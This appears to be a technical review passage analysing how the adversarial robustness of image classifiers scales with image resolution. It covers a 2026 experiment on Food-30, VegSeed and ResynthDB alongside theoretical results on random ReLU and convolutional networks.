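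They also tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Their theorem gives an upper bound of √(ln(1/V)/π) on the extra L2 distance this requires in the cube, where V is the smallest share of the cube that the classifier assigns to any label. With 30 labels of equal volume, the bound is about 1.0 at every image size. On Food-30, the extra distance for the average target was 1.7 at 64 pixels and 3.2 at 400. The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance fell from 3.6 to 2.6, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expected, but only because the untargeted distance grew faster than the extra distance.

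### What else changed with the resolution

The table above shows the best model at each image size, which is not always the same model. On VegSeed it was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at the larger sizes, all with adversarial training. If we use the ResNet50 at every size, the error falls 5.6-fold instead of 15-fold and the radius grows 2.6-fold, almost exactly as on Food-30. The apparent difference between these two datasets is therefore mostly due to a single unusually robust network.

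The adversarial training may also have been weaker at high resolution. Its attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If this is the L2 length of a step, as is usual for this attack, training never moved an image by more than 2 in L2 at any resolution. That limit corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.00033 at 64 pixels but only 0.0000083 at 400. Training against attacks of constant L2 size could easily push the results towards a constant L2 radius. This cannot fully explain the trend, because the models without adversarial training show it too.

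For the evaluation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the attack for up to 5,000 steps and tuned the step size for each model. This is reasonable, since a fixed step size might suit one resolution better than another. But the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and that bound may be tighter at some resolutions than at others.

The CLIP models resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so the encoder's input has the same number of entries whether the original picture is 256 or 400 pixels a side. From 256 to 400 pixels, the ordinary CLIP model's error still fell by a factor of 1.8 on Food-30, 2.1 on VegSeed and 2.6 on ResynthDB, so the number of entries reaching the encoder cannot be the reason. The resizing method may be responsible, or the classifier on top of CLIP may have learned to use finer detail.

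### Could the photographs themselves cause the fall?

Half of the proof for enlarged digits also works for photographs. A classifier for photographs at 400 pixels a side can average them down to 64 and then apply a 64-pixel classifier. Averaging divides the L2 size of any change by at least 6.25, so the combined classifier withstands L2 changes 6.25 times as large as the 64-pixel classifier does. For Food-30 this would give a radius of 12.3, compared with 5.2 for the best network that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained at 400 pixels. The mean squared error of a successful attack would be the same as at 64 pixels.

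The images therefore cannot force the error to fall at a given level of accuracy, provided that a 64-pixel classifier can reach that level. The fall on Food-30 has to come from the networks or from the way they were trained. (The argument assumes that the small classifier works as well on averaged pictures as on the shrunken ones it was trained on. The two should be very similar, and retraining could remove any difference.)

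The combined classifier is also only as accurate as the small one, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that models for smaller pictures typically made more mistakes without an attack. Some pictures may be recognisable only from fine detail, which an attacker may be able to erase with a small perturbation. This seems quite likely for ResynthDB, since shrinking an image may remove the traces its generator left. The argument does not rule out a tighter limit for classifiers that need this detail to be accurate.

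All of this is consistent with the constant L2 radius for a fixed U. That result compares a cube of large images of static with a cube of small ones. The small images are not the large ones at a lower resolution, because averaging a large image of static gives a small image that is nearly uniform grey. In the mean-brightness class, for example, the 95% radius is 0.57 at the larger size and 0.57/b after the images are shrunk by a factor of b. Returning to the larger size therefore multiplies the radius by b, as in pure enlargement.

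### Scaling that comes from the network

Networks can be less robust than the images require. Suppose a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of an image's n entries, and its weights are random with variance 1/n, a common choice at the start of training. The weight vector has length about 1 for every n, so an L2 attacker with budget ε can shift the sum by about ε. The sum is typically about as large as the root-mean-square entry of the image. If that is 0.5, the decision boundary lies within an L2 distance of 0.34 of the image for half of all random choices of weights, whatever the image's dimension.

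An L-infinity attacker can change every entry at once, so the absolute weights add up, to about 0.8√n. The corresponding distance is 0.0076 at CIFAR-10's input size and 0.0011 at ImageNet's. An L0 attacker changes the entries with the largest weights, and needs roughly √n of them, up to a logarithmic factor. This calculation holds for any image with the same root-mean-square entry, so it does not depend on whether the images are spread out or localised.

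*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extends this reasoning to networks with many layers. It assumes ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and weights initialized at random in the standard way. The gradient of an output with respect to one input entry is a sum over all paths through the network connecting them. The variance of the weights exactly compensates for the number of paths, so the L2 length of the gradient does not depend on n or on the arrangement of the layers. Its L1 length, which determines the effect of a small L-infinity attack, grows like √n.

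Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that vulnerability grows like √n in every norm. This is compatible with a constant L2 radius because they let the L2 budget grow like √n, which keeps the change per entry the same. They consider this scaling closer to what a person would notice.

They tested the theory by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. At each size, the networks had the same number of parameters and their filters covered the same proportion of the image. With ordinary training, the gradients and the vulnerability to a fixed L-infinity attack on test images grew like √n, while accuracy without an attack stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The networks achieved about the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every size, as if they had first reduced the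 images to 32 pixels a side.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves bounds on the distance to the decision boundary for random networks with extremely wide layers and images whose entries are of order 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the boundary is probably at least a constant distance away in L2 and at least a distance of order 1/√n away in L-infinity. But in any fixed direction, one can usually travel a constant fraction of the image's L2 length without meeting the boundary, so random noise is much less dangerous than an attack of the same size.

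These results describe growth rates, and the guaranteed distances are tiny. For a CIFAR-sized image with a root-mean-square entry of 0.5, the theorem gives a distance of at most 0.011 in L1 at a 5% chance of failure, which is less than three brightness levels on a single entry. De Palma and colleagues also measured the distances for trained networks. On MNIST they were close to those for random networks, and on CIFAR-10 training reduced them by about half an order of magnitude. They call 1/√n the universal scaling of adversarial perturbations relative to the size of the input. That claim is too broad, because the adversarially trained networks on enlarged MNIST do not follow it.

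*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves the corresponding upper limit for fully connected networks of fixed depth. A change of order 1/√n relative to the image's L2 length is probably enough to flip the sign of the output. The scale of the pixel values does not matter, since multiplying the input by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant. The proof shows that the network is almost linear in a fairly large region around the image, so one step along the gradient crosses the boundary.

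The depth has to stay fixed as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random network whose depth increases fast enough with n computes an almost constant function, so it has no adversarial examples. They leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves a similar result for convolutional networks, this time using concentration of measure. Rotating the channel values in the same way at every position of the image does not change the distribution of a random first layer. A fixed image under random weights therefore behaves like a randomly rotated image under fixed weights. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that nearly all rotated versions of the image are close to images with each of the two possible labels. The concentration is over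 the random weights, and the result holds for any single image.

The relevant dimension in Daniely's theorem is the number of channels at each position. The L2 change needed, relative to the L2 norm of the image, is of order one over the square root of this number. A colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, and the theorem for ReLU networks requires far more, so it does not predict the effect of enlarging ordinary photographs. It also proves that adversarial examples exist without giving a method for finding them.

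### Separating the data from the training

In L2, a fixed U and a random network both predict a constant radius. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured only L2, so even if their results had matched the 1/n curve perfectly, they could not have determined whether the geometry of the data or the network was the cause. They leave this question open. L-infinity measurements are more informative because the cube bound does not shrink with n in that norm, while the radius of a random network falls like 1/√n. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable in L-infinity as CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, which suggests that the networks are the cause. This trend disappeared after strong adversarial training, which confirms that explanation.

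A classifier that first shrinks the image by averaging pixels is a good baseline for real photographs. If a high-resolution network is less robust than this baseline at the same accuracy, the images are not what limits its robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this comparison on about 80,000 ImageNet images in 12 broad classes. Vulnerability again rose with resolution, but adversarial training at the full 256 pixels gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than training on shrunken copies, so the finer detail helped the defender.

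This seems to disagree with the falling robustness of the adversarially trained networks in the 2026 experiments. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the strength of the training and compared the whole range of results, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used one training recipe. The older experiment also used a very weak attack, 0.08% of the brightness scale, which is about a fortieth of the usual size for CIFAR-10. It is uncertain whether the benefit of finer detail holds for attacks of ordinary size.

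Attacks on trained networks cannot establish a limit for all classifiers, no matter how many networks are tested. The most direct evidence would be estimates of the concentration function for the same photographs at several resolutions. The published estimates that use real images cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point out. Some results for small images would carry over to larger ones, however. Suppose a search at 32 pixels a side finds an error set that hardly grows at an L2 budget of 0.5. The 224-pixel images that fall in that set when averaged down to 32 pixels form an error set of the same probability, and at an L2 budget of 3.5 this set grows no more than the small one does at 0.5. The same holds in L-infinity with the budget unchanged.
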